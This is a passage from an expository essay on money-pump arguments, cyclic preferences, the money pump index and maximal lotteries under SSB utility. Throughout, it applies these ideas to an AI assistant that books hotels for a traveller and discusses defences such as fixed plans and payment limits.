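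Later experiments found that people could learn to be consistent while losing little or no money. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren reported in 2003 that the effect of a money pump extended to hypothetical gambles, including gambles on seeing a grizzly bear. In 2007 Cherry and Shogren got similar results by explaining the pump with made-up examples. But subjects may not have learned quite the right lesson. They mostly became consistent by lowering their prices for the long-shot bets, and they then priced other long shots lower too, even where there was no contradiction to remove.

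Loomes and colleagues doubt that these experiments are a good guide to ordinary markets, where people rarely suffer an obvious loss within minutes of the choice that caused it. They ran repeated markets in which nobody used a money pump on the subjects. The gap between people's buying and selling prices shrank with experience, but preference reversals did not fade.

The experiments show that inconsistent answers can be turned into a loss, and that people who see the loss soon change their answers. They do not measure how often people would enter a money pump that they were free to leave.

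### Losses at the supermarket

Economists have also looked for potential losses in what people buy. Their measure treats a household that buys one basket of goods when it could have afforded another as preferring the first. If the household buys the second basket at other prices when it could have afforded the first, it has contradicted itself. This resembles the switch between X and Y more than the three-hotel cycle, although here prices change rather than descriptions.

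Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, gives a small example. Treat the amounts as dollars:

| | Cost of basket 1 | Cost of basket 2 | Household buys | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | $11 | $8 | Basket 1 | $3 |
| Second month | $7 | $9 | Basket 2 | $2 |

An exploiter with basket 1 in stock could sell it to the household for $11 in the first month and buy basket 2 for $8. In the second month, the exploiter could sell basket 2 for $9 and buy back basket 1 for $7. The exploiter's stock is the same as before, with a profit of $3 + $2 = $5. The money pump index divides this profit by what the household spent:

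(3 + 2) / (11 + 9) = 5/20 = 25%

The household loses this money even if there is no exploiter. It paid $20 for two baskets it could have had for $15 by buying them in the other order. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026) prove a general version of this in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*. They make the standard assumption that the household's satisfaction adds up from one purchase to the next. The most an exploiter could extract from a series of purchases then equals the least the household must have overpaid, whatever its exact tastes.

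*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) introduced the index and applied it to two years of food purchases by 494 American households. Of these, 396 contradicted themselves at least once, and all but one of them had a contradiction involving just two baskets. The contradictions were usually small, with an average index of about 6%, or $12.80 of the average household's $213 monthly food spending. The index was higher for poorer, older and less educated households.

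Even that modest figure may not reflect inconsistent preferences. Echenique and colleagues used shelf prices, but shoppers sometimes had coupons, so a household could look inconsistent when it was only responding to a discount missing from the data. When they allowed for price errors as large as the typical variation in coupon discounts, they could not rule out this explanation for any household's violations. Their test is lenient and prone to missing real inconsistency, but even when they assumed price errors a fifth as large, it ruled out this explanation for only about 5% of the violations.

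They also looked only at cycles of up to four baskets, because 26 four-week periods can form about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles. The exact calculation is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly for every large set of purchases. Kader samples cycles instead. The method puts the periods in a random order, collects all the two-period cycles along with longer ones formed from neighbouring periods, and repeats this about 1,200 times for each household. It then corrects for short cycles turning up more often than long ones.

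For the same 396 households, Kader estimates an average index of 6.07%, compared with 6.10% from short cycles alone, so the earlier shortcut was accurate. The highest household average was 27.8%, and the worst single cycle reached 40.1%. The new figures come from the same purchases in the early 1990s and have the same problem with coupons. They also measure what someone could have extracted, and nobody actually took $12.80 a month from these shoppers. Echenique and colleagues call their exploiter "a fictional character".

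### When an AI agent does the trading

None of this evidence involves an AI agent trading for a person, so what follows is inference from how the pumps work.

An assistant that always follows the traveller's more frequent choice in each pair would be easier to pump than the traveller. If the traveller accepted each offer independently, at the rates in the record, the chance of accepting all three would be 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 34%. In the standard pump, where the first refusal ends the offers, the traveller would lose about $6.80 in fees on average. The assistant never makes the occasional refusals that protect the traveller, so it completes the lap every time and pays $15.

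Speed increases the loss. A person who needs ten minutes for each change of booking will soon stop, but an assistant that answered one offer a minute, day and night, would complete 20 laps and spend $300 every hour.

An exploiter who doesn't know the traveller's preferences can also learn them by making offers to the agent, since a refusal costs nothing and an acceptance brings in a fee. With three hotels, there are only three pairs to test. For example, if the exploiter knows that the traveller would pay no more than $16 for a switch, four more offers are enough to find the limit to within a dollar, by halving the range each time. The exploiter could test different descriptions of X and Y in the same way.

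An exploiter may gain little from being able to predict each purchase. In Lanier and colleagues' model, an exploiter who knows only how often each set of prices occurs and how often the consumer buys each basket makes as much per period, in the long run, as one who foresees everything. The model assumes that these frequencies stay stable, as they might for an assistant that buys the same kinds of things every week.

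Loomes and colleagues suggest that outside the laboratory, open money pumping occurs mainly in confidence tricks, and that people avoid these more through habits such as ignoring unsolicited offers than through consistent preferences. An assistant whose job is to consider every offer on its merits lacks that defence.

Most losses are still likely to be small. The exploiter has to supply real rooms and cover the cost of cancelling them, so a scheme that earns $5 a switch fails if each switch costs the exploiter $6. A change fee above $5 would keep the assistant from leaving the first hotel. Few sellers would find it worthwhile to look for the rare traveller with a stable cycle, but sellers already routinely test which wording sells better, and the rewording pump requires little more than that.

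The traveller may also notice what is happening, as Lichtenstein's student did within three trades. Chu and Chu's subjects changed their answers after a few losses. But these people made the trades themselves and saw each loss as it happened. A traveller whose assistant pays the fees will learn about them from a card statement, perhaps weeks later, and will otherwise see only that the booking is still at hotel A.

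## Can the agent stop the loss and leave the preferences alone?

The assistant can stop the loss without changing the traveller's preferences, but only by refusing some switch that the traveller would accept. It could keep to a plan, follow a rule about which rooms to accept, or limit what it spends on fees. The hotel the traveller ends up in depends on which of these defences the assistant uses.

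Resolute choice means making a plan and keeping to it, even when following a later preference would mean abandoning it. In the standard pump, where a refusal ends the offers, the assistant could end up with A for nothing, C for $5, B for $10 or A for $15. Thoma (2024), in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them*, applies a test from voting theory to whole series of choices like this one. Option X covers option Y if the person prefers X to Y and to every option they like less than Y. The only outcome the traveller likes less than A for $15 is B for $10. They prefer A for nothing to both, so A for nothing covers A for $15. No outcome covers any of the other three, so a resolute assistant can aim for any of them. The simplest plan is to keep A.

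A rule requires less foresight. The assistant could refuse any room already given up if the total cost is now higher. Starting from A, it accepts C, then B, and then refuses to return to A. The traveller ends up with B and has paid $10, despite preferring A to B. Under a stricter rule, the assistant refuses any room that the traveller ranks below one already given up. It accepts C for $5 but refuses B, because B ranks below A. A spending limit of $5 per booking has the same result.

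| Defence | Starting from A | Starting from B | Starting from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan to keep the original room | A, $0 | B, $0 | C, $0 |
| Never take back the same room at a higher total cost | B, $10 | C, $10 | A, $10 |
| Never accept a room ranked below one given up | C, $5 | A, $5 | B, $5 |
| Spend no more than $5 | C, $5 | A, $5 | B, $5 |

Every rule in the table limits the loss, but under each one the final hotel depends on where the trading began. The rule against taking back the same room does worst, because it always leaves the traveller paying $10 for a hotel they like less than the one they started with.

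That rule is also easy to get around, because an exploiter could add a free bottle of water to the third offer so that A is no longer quite the same room. The rule does limit the loss from rewording to one $5 fee, provided the assistant's log identifies X and Y by name rather than by description.

A spending limit is harder to evade, but it also blocks useful switches. Suppose a traveller who consistently ranks A over B over C has booked C and is offered B and then A. A $5 limit lets the assistant switch to B but not to A, while either rule would allow both switches. The limit also fails against the upfront pump, in which an assistant that plans backward pays $5 at the start to keep the traveller's current room. To prevent that, the assistant needs a rule against paying for a room the traveller already has.

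Some harmful series of choices never return to the start. Thoma discusses the philosopher Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", who gets money for each small increase in pain. This person always prefers the higher of two neighbouring settings, but prefers the first setting to the last, which brings great wealth and torturous pain. In a hotel version, the traveller would keep accepting a slightly better room a slightly longer walk from the station, and would end up in a luxurious hotel two hours away. The rule against taking back the same room would never apply. The stricter rule would stop the series once the traveller preferred some earlier hotel to the next one on offer.

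### Is refusing a switch already a repair?

The upfront pump makes the resemblance to repair easy to see. A resolute assistant has three plans there that cost nothing, and each goes against one of the traveller's preferences:

| Plan | Preference it goes against | Consistent ranking with the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything and keep A | C over A | A, B, C |
| Take B | A over B | B, C, A |
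| Take C | B over C | C, A, B |

Someone who watched only this series could not tell the resolute assistant from one that had replaced the cycle with a ranking. Keeping A also contradicts the record less than taking B does, because it goes against a preference of 6 to 4 rather than one of 8 to 2. An assistant that chose its plan for that reason would be reasoning in the same way as one that looked for the ranking closest to the record.

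If only A and C have rooms on the next trip, an assistant that has adopted the ranking A, B, C will book A. The resolute assistant has finished its plan, so it can book C, as the traveller usually would. Refusing a switch therefore works like a correction that lasts for one series of offers. If the resolute assistant applied the same plan to every later trip, the two assistants would no longer differ.

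Repairing the preferences might not stop the losses. In an example adapted from Rabinowicz, a couple share a hotel booking that either can change. One partner ranks the hotels C, A, B from best to worst, and the other prefers B to C. Starting from A, the first partner pays to move to C, the second pays to move to B, and the first pays to move back to A. Neither partner has cyclic preferences to repair, but a rule in their shared assistant would still stop the trading.

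Preferences without cycles can also lead to this kind of loss. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue that, under general conditions, people who avoid bets with unknown odds will also give up, for no gain, what they could have kept for free. An assistant that corrected every exploitable preference would also have to change its principal's attitude to risk.

### The case against resolute choice

Gustafsson argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that resolute choice cannot defend cyclic preferences. His argument relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the person can still reach from that point. At the last offer in the upfront pump, the traveller can have C or A and prefers C. Under this principle, the earlier plan to keep A doesn't affect whether taking C is rational.

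A person who keeps A at that point needs some reason for doing so, and Gustafsson rejects each of the usual ones:

- The person may still prefer C and keep A regardless. But if the preference already takes in everything the person cares about, keeping A is irrational.
- Adopting the plan may have changed the preference. In that case the person had to give up the original preferences to escape the pump, which supports the view that those preferences were irrational.
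- The plan may have left the person unable to take C. People can usually abandon their plans, though, and a way of binding oneself would be an extra option that the original problem did not include.
- The person may care about sticking to plans. Gustafsson replies that having once made a plan is no reason to follow it, and that a lost chance to keep A for free is a sunk cost.

Thoma replies by rejecting separability and judging the series as a whole. Someone choosing from hotels A, B and C all at once will prefer another hotel to whichever one they take. Thoma argues that if this can be rational in a single choice, it is no more strange to go against one preference during a series to avoid a clearly bad result.

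For Gustafsson, a preference between two hotels settles any choice in which only those two remain. Thoma instead treats it as one part of a larger set of preferences, and the traveller can ask which final outcomes satisfy the whole set poorly. Thoma's view seems better suited to an assistant, which is responsible for the final booking and the total bill.

Rabinowicz takes a position between them. A resolute person with cyclic preferences can escape exploitation, as long as at least one of the available outcomes is worth choosing. But resoluteness is a form of self-control that people have in different degrees, and Rabinowicz does not think rationality requires it. A person should consider only plans they expect to carry out. Someone who knows they will give in at the last offer can't count on a plan to refuse it.

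An assistant could also avoid money pumps by never trading, so avoiding them is a low standard. *On money pumps* (2001) adds a requirement called "maximal opportunism" and shows that behaviour can meet it and be invulnerable to money pumps without satisfying any of the standard consistency assumptions. Two further conditions are needed before the behaviour has to follow a consistent ordering.

### When the plan can be fixed in advance

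Most of Gustafsson's objections concern a person who makes a plan and later wants to abandon it. When an assistant chooses for the traveller, refusing C may disappoint the traveller, who prefers it, but the assistant does not have to act against a preference of its own.

An assistant can also be bound to a plan more firmly than a person can. A developer could write a limit into the payment system that blocks a second change fee, whatever the assistant concludes about the offer. This is safer than putting the plan in a language model's instructions, which a seller might persuade the model to ignore.

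Gustafsson's point about the extra option still applies. Rabinowicz replied that "a resolute agent is not a robot", because a resolute person faces a new decision at each step and could still deviate. An assistant with a fixed payment limit makes no such decision and cannot deviate, so his reply doesn't apply to it. We therefore can't use the limit to settle whether cyclic preferences are rational. It still benefits the traveller by keeping the fees to $5 instead of $15.

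Gustafsson also notes that if binding oneself costs enough, a person with cyclic preferences would rather not do it, and the original money pump works again. One possible case is enough for a philosophical argument. In practice, though, the seller doesn't set the price of a payment limit, and a developer can build the limit once for many travellers.

It is harder to know when to release the assistant from its plan. Suppose the traveller hurts a knee after booking A. Switching to C now makes sense, but a fixed plan would prevent it. If the assistant can make exceptions for new facts, an exploiter will try to supply some. The assistant could let only the traveller release it from the plan, and show the fees already paid when it asks. That protects against a seller who deals only with the assistant, but not against one who can persuade the traveller.

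### Describing the outcomes more finely

Another way to defend the preferences is to deny that they form a cycle. The A the traveller starts with and the A they regain after giving it up might count as different outcomes. If so, the three switches, from A to C, C to B, and B back to A, reveal a consistent ranking, with the regained A first, then B, then C, and the original A last.

But on this description the traveller has lost nothing, because they have paid $15 to move from their least preferred outcome to their most preferred one. Anyone who wants to stop the trading has to describe the outcomes differently and say that the traveller prefers B to getting A back after giving it up. Redescribing the outcomes can therefore justify either completing the circle or refusing to complete it.

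Gustafsson objects that if outcomes can be divided without limit, any sequence of choices can satisfy the consistency requirement, which then rules out nothing. His solution is to treat two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them. The lost chance to keep A is a sunk cost that a rational person shouldn't care about, so the regained A counts as the same outcome as the original A.

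In the online discussion *A confusion about preference orderings*, contributors disagree about how much this matters. One argues that preferences properly apply to whole histories of the world, so an agent that enjoys paying to go round in circles is not being irrational. Another replies that a theory about whole histories has almost no content, since nobody chooses between two whole histories.

According to the first contributor, money-pump arguments still work for anyone whose preferences don't depend on the trades themselves. Someone who likes green shirts at weekends and red ones on weekdays might pay $1 to swap every Saturday and Monday without being money-pumped. But suppose they hold a ticket for a red shirt next Monday, and for that day they prefer yellow to red, green to yellow, and red to green. They could swap the ticket for a yellow shirt, then a green one, and then pay $1 to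 get the original back. If they care only about the shirt and the money, they have lost a dollar.

For the assistant, the answer depends on the traveller. The regained room has the same bed and the same walk to the station, so most travellers would probably see it as the same room with $15 in fees. Some might also hate having been exploited. Gustafsson considers it irrational to care about that for its own sake, but an assistant working for such a person doesn't need to talk them out of it. The assistant should not, however, invent a preference for regained rooms to explain the fees.

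### Do coherence arguments reach the agent's goal?

Writers on AI safety have often made the broader claim that "coherence theorems" show that any agent will waste things it wants unless it acts as if it were maximizing expected utility. Expected utility is the average value of the possible results, weighted by their probability. Capable agents would avoid such waste, so on this view they would all become expected utility maximizers. If that were right, a capable assistant might seem unable to act on the traveller's cyclic preferences.

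The theorems usually cited do not show this. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences fit an expected-utility function exactly when they meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** the person's preferences and indifferences fit a single consistent order.
- **Independence:** mixing the same chance of a third option into two others does not change which of them the person prefers.
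- **Continuity:** if one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is better than the middle option, and another such gamble is worse.

The theorem does not show that an agent that breaks these conditions will lose anything. The complete class theorem does concern needlessly bad strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Showing that an agent must meet the four conditions to avoid needless losses requires money-pump arguments, which depend on assumptions such as separability.

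Defenders of the broader claim can reply that a short summary of any theorem leaves out some assumptions, and that a narrower theorem is easy to prove. Suppose the price an agent will pay or demand for each switch depends only on the room it holds and the room on offer. If no round trip can cost this agent money overall, its preferences cannot form a cycle. The traveller would pay $5 for each of three switches, or $15 for a round trip. To avoid an overall loss while still paying $5 for each of the first two switches, the traveller would have to demand at least $10 to make the third.

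This theorem shows only that the preferences have no cycles, which is a much weaker condition than maximizing expected utility. It also applies only to agents without memory. An assistant that keeps a log can accept A for someone who has never held it and later refuse to take it back, so it has no fixed price for A.

Memory also helps with incomplete preferences. Suppose someone can't rank a seaside room against a mountain room, even if one costs $5 more. They might swap the seaside room for the mountain room, and later pay $5 to swap back. An assistant with the stricter rule would refuse the second swap, because the seaside room with a fee is worse than the one already given up. The refusal doesn't go against any preference, because the person has none between the mountain room and the seaside room with a fee. As long as strict preferences are transitive and the agent can foresee the offers,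 the rule never has to override a strict preference. It does override one in the traveller's cycle, because it refuses B when the traveller prefers B to C.

Even if a coherence argument succeeds, it applies to whatever guides the agent's own choices, which need not be a copy of the traveller's preferences. Suppose the assistant gives a trip 100 points if the first booking matches the traveller's usual choice between the two hotels available, and subtracts one point for every dollar of change fees. Because the scores are numbers, they always rank trips consistently. Yet the assistant will book A when the choice is between A and B, B when it is between B and C, and C when it is between C and A. In the standard money pump, each switch would lose five points and gain none, so the assistant refuses them all.

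The assistant thus has a consistent goal while serving cyclic preferences, but a consistent goal guarantees very little by itself. An assistant that scored a point for every offer accepted in line with the traveller's preferences would be just as consistent, and it would spend $15 each time around the cycle. The first score protects the traveller because it counts fees as a cost.

The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou, whose book *Choosing Well* Thoma discusses, proposes that it is irrational to end up with an option that is identical to another available one except in a single respect, and worse in that respect. On this principle, being pumped is irrational because the traveller pays $15 for A when they could have had A for nothing. This is less controversial than objecting that the traveller ends up with something they like less than an alternative. That is true of every hotel in the cycle,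 so objecting to it assumes that cyclic preferences are irrational, which is what the money-pump argument was supposed to prove.

Andreou's principle rules out completing the circle but allows the preferences that led to it. It requires only that the traveller prefers more money to less, which they already do. *Better than* makes the related argument that the relation "better than" can be free of cycles even if rational preferences are not. If so, an assistant might aim at what is better for the traveller without first making their preferences consistent.

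The scored assistant prevents the loss, but it refuses even a single move from A to C, for which the traveller would gladly have spent $5. It also has no basis for choosing when all three hotels have rooms at the first booking, because the traveller's record contains only choices between two hotels.

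## Can an agent choose well by cyclic preferences as they stand?

When all three hotels have rooms, the traveller prefers another hotel to whichever one the assistant books. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, blamed this difficulty partly on "a lack of imagination". The traveller can also compare lotteries, which are random choices with stated chances, such as a coin toss between A and C. Even someone with cyclic preferences then has at least one lottery to which they prefer no other hotel or lottery. The assistant could draw the hotel from that lottery and leave all three preferences as they are.

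### A number for each pair

An ordinary utility function gives each option a number. Fishburn instead gives each pair of options a number, φ(p, q), for how strongly the person prefers p to q. Here p and q can be hotels or lotteries, and the numbers follow three rules:

- The person prefers p to q exactly when φ(p, q) is positive.
- Swapping the options changes the sign, so φ(q, p) = −φ(p, q). Mathematicians call this skew-symmetry.
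- The number for a lottery is the average of the numbers for its possible results, weighted by their chances. This holds for both p and q, which makes φ bilinear.

The theory is therefore called skew-symmetric bilinear utility, or SSB utility. Suppose the assistant measures strength by the margins in the traveller's record. A beat B by 8 to 2, so φ(A, B) = 6. Likewise, φ(B, C) = 4 and φ(C, A) = 2. To compare B with a coin toss between A and C, the assistant averages 6 for A against B and −4 for C against B. The result is 1, so the traveller prefers the coin toss to B.

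Expected utility is the special case in which φ(p, q) = u(p) − u(q), where u is the expected utility of each lottery. In that case the three numbers around a cycle must cancel out:

[u(A) − u(B)] + [u(B) − u(C)] + [u(C) − u(A)] = 0

The traveller's numbers add up to 12, so no function u fits them.

SSB utility keeps two of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, completeness and continuity, and drops transitivity and independence. The traveller's preferences also violate independence. They prefer A to B, but they are indifferent between a coin toss for A or C and a coin toss for B or C, because the four possible pairings of outcomes score 6, −2, −4 and 0, which sum to zero.

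Fishburn replaces the conditions he dropped with two weaker ones, convexity and symmetry. Convexity requires, for example, that someone who prefers p to both q and r also prefers p to any lottery between q and r. Symmetry, which is more technical, lets one number describe the preference between two options in both directions. Fishburn shows that in a three-way cycle symmetry follows from continuity and convexity, so the traveller's preferences only have to meet those two.

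Regret theory coincides with SSB utility when the gambles are independent, meaning that the payout of one doesn't affect the payout of the other (Brandl and Brandt, 2017, *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*). The gambles with numbered tickets were not independent, because a single ticket settled all three payouts. If each gamble had its own draw, the same person would prefer the long shot to the likely win, by 138 to 121 on the scale used earlier, and the cycle would disappear.

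Under SSB utility, someone can choose the likely win of £8 over the long shot and still price the long shot higher, at £5 for example. But they can't price it at £8 or more if they never prefer a smaller sum to a larger one. Fishburn thought only the first pattern reasonable.

### Why there is always an unbeaten lottery

A maximal lottery is one to which the person prefers no other option or lottery, so φ(p, q) is at least zero whatever q is. The proof that one exists treats the preferences as a game:

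1. Two players each secretly name a hotel. If the first names x and the second names y, the second pays the first φ(x, y) dollars, and a negative number means that the first pays the second. Either player may choose at random.
2. One player's gain is the other's loss. For any such game with a finite list of choices, John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 gives a value, v. The first player has a lottery that wins at least v on average whatever the second does, and the second has a lottery that holds the first to v.
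3. Skew-symmetry makes the game the same from both seats. If v were above zero, the second player could copy the first player's lottery and also be sure of winning on average, which is impossible. If v were below zero, the first could copy the second, with the same result. So v is zero.
4. The first player's lottery therefore scores at least zero against every hotel. Because φ averages over chances, it also scores at least zero against every lottery, which makes it maximal.

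Nothing in these steps requires the preferences to be transitive.

### The lottery for the three hotels

Let a, b and c be the chances of booking A, B and C. No hotel can score above zero against a maximal lottery. A lottery scores exactly zero against itself, and that score is the weighted average of its hotels' scores, so every hotel the assistant might book must score exactly zero. In a three-way cycle, all three hotels must have some chance of being booked. If the assistant left out C, it would have to book A every time, and A loses to C.

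For A to score zero, 6b must equal 2c, so c is three times b. For C to score zero, 2a must equal 4b, so a is twice b. The chances add up to 1, so b = 1/6.

| Hotel | Chance | Score against the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 6 × 1/6 − 2 × 1/2 = 0 |
| B | 1/6 | 4 × 1/2 − 6 × 1/3 = 0 |
| C | 1/2 | 2 × 1/3 − 4 × 1/6 = 0 |

In any three-way cycle, each hotel's chance is proportional to the margin between the other two. Here those margins are 4, 2 and 6.

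C gets the largest chance because the only hotel that beats it is B, and the lottery seldom picks B because A beats B so heavily. The nearest ordering puts C last because it drops the narrowest preference, C's win over A, whereas the lottery keeps all three preferences.

The lottery counts as "choosing well" only in a modest sense, because the traveller prefers nothing to it but doesn't prefer it to any of the hotels either. Fishburn notes that the same mixture is both a best and a worst choice among all lotteries over the three. Brandl and Brandt add that this happens only when the lottery gives every option some chance. If a fourth hotel, D, lost to the other three, the lottery would give it no chance, and the traveller would strictly prefer the lottery to D.

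### Are choice counts strengths of preference?

Using 6, 4 and 2 as strengths is an assumption. The traveller may have chosen A over B eight times out of ten because A is much better, or because A is only slightly better but the difference is easy to see. Other readings of the same record give different lotteries:

| How the assistant reads the record | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every preference is equally strong | 33% | 33% | 33% |
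| Strength is the margin (6, 4, 2) | 33% | 17% | 50% |
| Strength is the margin cubed (216, 64, 8) | 22% | 3% | 75% |

The theory gives no reason to prefer any of these readings. The result also depends heavily on the preference for C over A, which is the one most likely to be noise. If the traveller had chosen C over A five times instead of six, booking A for certain would have been maximal, along with any lottery between A and C that gave A at least a 40% chance. If they had chosen C four times, only booking A for certain would have been maximal. Changing two close choices out of 30 would therefore cut the chance of C from 50% to zero.

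The assistant could measure strength directly by asking about lotteries. It might ask, "What chance of A, with C otherwise, would be as good to you as B?" If the margins are the right strengths, the answer should be 40%, because 0.4 × 6 = 0.6 × 4. Likewise, a 75% chance of C, with B otherwise, should be as good as A.

Those two answers fix the ratios between all three strengths, and the lottery depends only on those ratios. Fishburn proves that the two answers also determine the third, so C should be as good as a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of B. The assistant could ask about that as a check. But many travellers would probably struggle with such questions, and inconsistent answers would leave the assistant no better informed than before.

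### What voting theory adds

Maximal lotteries come from voting theory, where the margin between two options is the difference between the numbers of voters who prefer each one. Germain Kreweras first considered them in 1965, in a version that uses only which option wins each pair. Fishburn independently proposed them in 1984, in a form that can also use the size of each margin. Economists, political scientists and computer scientists have since rediscovered them, and some methods for training AI models on human comparisons also compute them.

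Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, proved that choosing maximal lotteries is the only method that meets two requirements, given some mild background conditions:

- **Population-consistency:** if two separate groups of voters would each choose a certain lottery, the two groups together would choose it as well.
- **Composition-consistency:** adding near-copies of an option leaves the chances of the other options alone. The copies share the original's chance in the proportions they would get in a contest among themselves.

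For the traveller, the two groups could be winter trips and summer trips. If the assistant would use the same lottery for both records, it should use that lottery for the combined record. The second requirement prevents a hotel from increasing its chances by listing the same room under several names. If B appeared twice, A would keep its 1/3 and C its 1/2, and the two listings would share the remaining 1/6. Brandl and colleagues also show that no method can meet both requirements without using chance.

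Their uniqueness proof assumes that each voter has a consistent ranking. The traveller's 30 choices cannot have come from ten consistent rounds, so the proof does not strictly cover this case. Maximal lotteries still meet both requirements when individual preferences are cyclic, but other methods might meet them too.

The original theorem described an electorate only by the fraction of voters with each ranking. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, prove the theorem for any finite number of voters, with a weaker continuity condition and without requiring the chances to be ratios of whole numbers. They also show that it needs an unlimited supply of possible options, because some other methods meet both requirements when the list is fixed at four or more. They leave open whether the theorem needs the assumption that copying the whole electorate doesn't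 change the result.

A result in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* applies more directly to one person. Economists often test choices for two kinds of consistency. Contraction requires that an option chosen from a list still be chosen when other options are removed. Expansion requires that an option chosen from each of two lists also be chosen from the combined list. Brandl and Brandt prove that when lotteries between options are always available, choices pass both tests if and only if the person picks maximal options according to continuous and convex preferences. These preferences need not be transitive, which weakens the argument that people need transitive preferences to choose consistently.

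### When the assistant books for several people

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship can always combine people's rankings into a group ranking that meets two conditions. The group must prefer one option to another whenever everyone in it does, and its ranking of any two options must depend only on how its members rank those two.

Brandl and Brandt keep both conditions, but they allow lotteries and let the group's preferences be intransitive. Given at least five possible options and a wide enough range of preferences, they find that exactly one method meets these conditions and treats everyone equally. It adds up each person's φ and then finds a maximal lottery.

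The method works only if each person's φ is 1, 0 or −1 for every pair of options, so a strong preference counts no more than a weak one. For the three friends who rank the hotels in a circle, it gives each hotel a one-third chance. If the traveller joined them, the assistant would have to replace the strengths of 6, 4 and 2 with 1, 1 and 1, discarding the differences in strength that gave the traveller a half chance of C when booking alone.

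The friends at least have no reason to withhold their preferences from the assistant. Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer (2015) prove in *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* that when an agent chooses lotteries in this way, no group of people can do better by staying out, judged by the sum of its members' preferences.

### An urn that finds the lottery

An assistant could also approach a maximal lottery without calculating anything. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (Brandl and Brandt, 2021) describes an urn full of balls, each labelled with an option. In each round, a randomly chosen voter draws two balls and picks the option they prefer, which becomes the decision for that round. The voter relabels the losing ball with the winner's name and puts both balls back. Occasionally, someone instead draws a single ball and gives it a random label.

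If the urn holds enough balls and random relabelling is rare enough, the mix of labels will be close to a maximal lottery nearly all the time, whatever the starting labels. The decisions, averaged over many rounds, will also be close to it. Without random relabelling, every ball would eventually have the same label. If relabelling is too rare for the number of balls, they will all have the same label most of the time.

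The process also works for one person with cyclic preferences. If the traveller always gave the same answer for each pair, the urn would settle near 1/3 for each hotel. If their answers varied at the rates in the record, it would settle near 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2.

It would take far too long for hotel bookings, though. In one of Brandl and Brandt's simulations, 900 voters with consistent rankings produce margins of 450, 300 and 150 around the cycle. These are in the same proportions as the traveller's margins, so the lottery is the same. The simulation used 50,000 balls and ran for ten million rounds. The urn is much faster when one option beats all the others, but a traveller with such a favourite doesn't need a lottery. In one such simulation with 50 balls, the winner held at least 90% of the urn in all but three rounds from round 177 onwards.

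The urn is more promising where people make many small choices and their tastes change, because it adjusts to new preferences without anyone keeping a record of the old ones. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* suggests using maximal lotteries to pick songs for an internet radio station based on its listeners' preferences, and an urn could do this.

### Does the lottery stop the money pump?

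Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) report that most theorists consider intransitive preferences irrational, but name Fishburn among the exceptions. Fishburn agreed that it is irrational to be a money pump, but found it hard to imagine a sensible person playing along once they understood the game. He also objected that the money pump involves strategy and deception, which go beyond the basic problem of choosing.

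That objection doesn't work against the money pumps philosophers now use. *Money-Pump Arguments* requires the victim to know the whole decision problem in advance, and the upfront pump exploits an assistant that foresees every offer.

Fishburn's other reply relies on the maximal lottery. As Brandl and Brandt put it, the pump works by offering two hotels at a time, so the person never gets to choose from the full set. Someone who could choose any hotel or lottery would take the maximal lottery and have no reason to exchange it.

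This is correct as long as the traveller holds a ticket for the lottery. Suppose the exploiter offers to replace the ticket with a room at A for $5. The ticket and the room tie, so the assistant refuses to pay. It would refuse to pay for B, C or any other lottery for the same reason.

Then the assistant draws C. The traveller now has a room at C and prefers B, so the exploiter can start the usual three switches and collect $15. The lottery protects the traveller only until the draw, unless the draw is final.

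The assistant could make the lottery's result final by booking a non-refundable room, or by resolving to keep whichever room comes up. In both cases, the commitment stops the pump. An assistant that can commit could have kept any of the three hotels without a lottery, so the lottery only helps it decide which one to keep.

The reply also assumes that all three hotels are available at once. An exploiter who controls the rooms can offer only C to a traveller who holds A. The traveller prefers C to A, and the assistant could create lotteries only between those two rooms.

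*Nontransitive Preferences in Decision Theory* (Fishburn, 1991) objects that the money pump "applies transitive thinking" to an intransitive world, since it measures the loss in money. But the traveller prefers more money to less, so the $15 is also a loss by their own preferences.

### Trading on both sides of a draw

Using SSB utility seems to expose an agent to another way of losing money. An online post, *Money pumping*, describes a "weak money pump", in which the victim trades both before and after a draw and ends up with what they would have had without trading, minus the fees.

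Suppose the traveller holds a ticket with a 60% chance of C and a 40% chance of B. The exploiter offers a free contract that turns C into A and B into C:

| Result of the draw | Old ticket | New ticket | Traveller's preference after the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | C | A | C |
| 40% | B | C | B |

If the assistant compares the tickets by their overall chances, the new one scores 0.08 against the old one, so the traveller slightly prefers it and the assistant accepts. After the draw, whichever result came up, the traveller prefers what the old ticket would have given them and pays $5 to get it.

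Fishburn has an answer to this, because he accepted reducing gambles to their probabilities only when the events behind them are independent. The formula for φ multiplies the probabilities as though each ticket had its own draw, but here one draw decides both. If the assistant compares the tickets result by result, the new one is worse in both rows, so the assistant refuses the contract. An assistant that uses SSB utility therefore has to check whether two lotteries depend on the same event. That check does not prevent the ordinary pump that begins once the traveller has a room at C.

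### Do risks already run still count?

The ordinary pump restarts after the draw because the assistant treats the room at C as though no draw had happened. Decision theorists call this consequentialism. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* describes it as evaluating an act only by the consequences it may have, which don't include a chance of A that is already gone. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, lists handling such series of decisions among the main challenges for theories that depart from expected utility. The economist Peter Hammond had already shown that someone who ignores past risks and carries out their plans must maximize expected utility.

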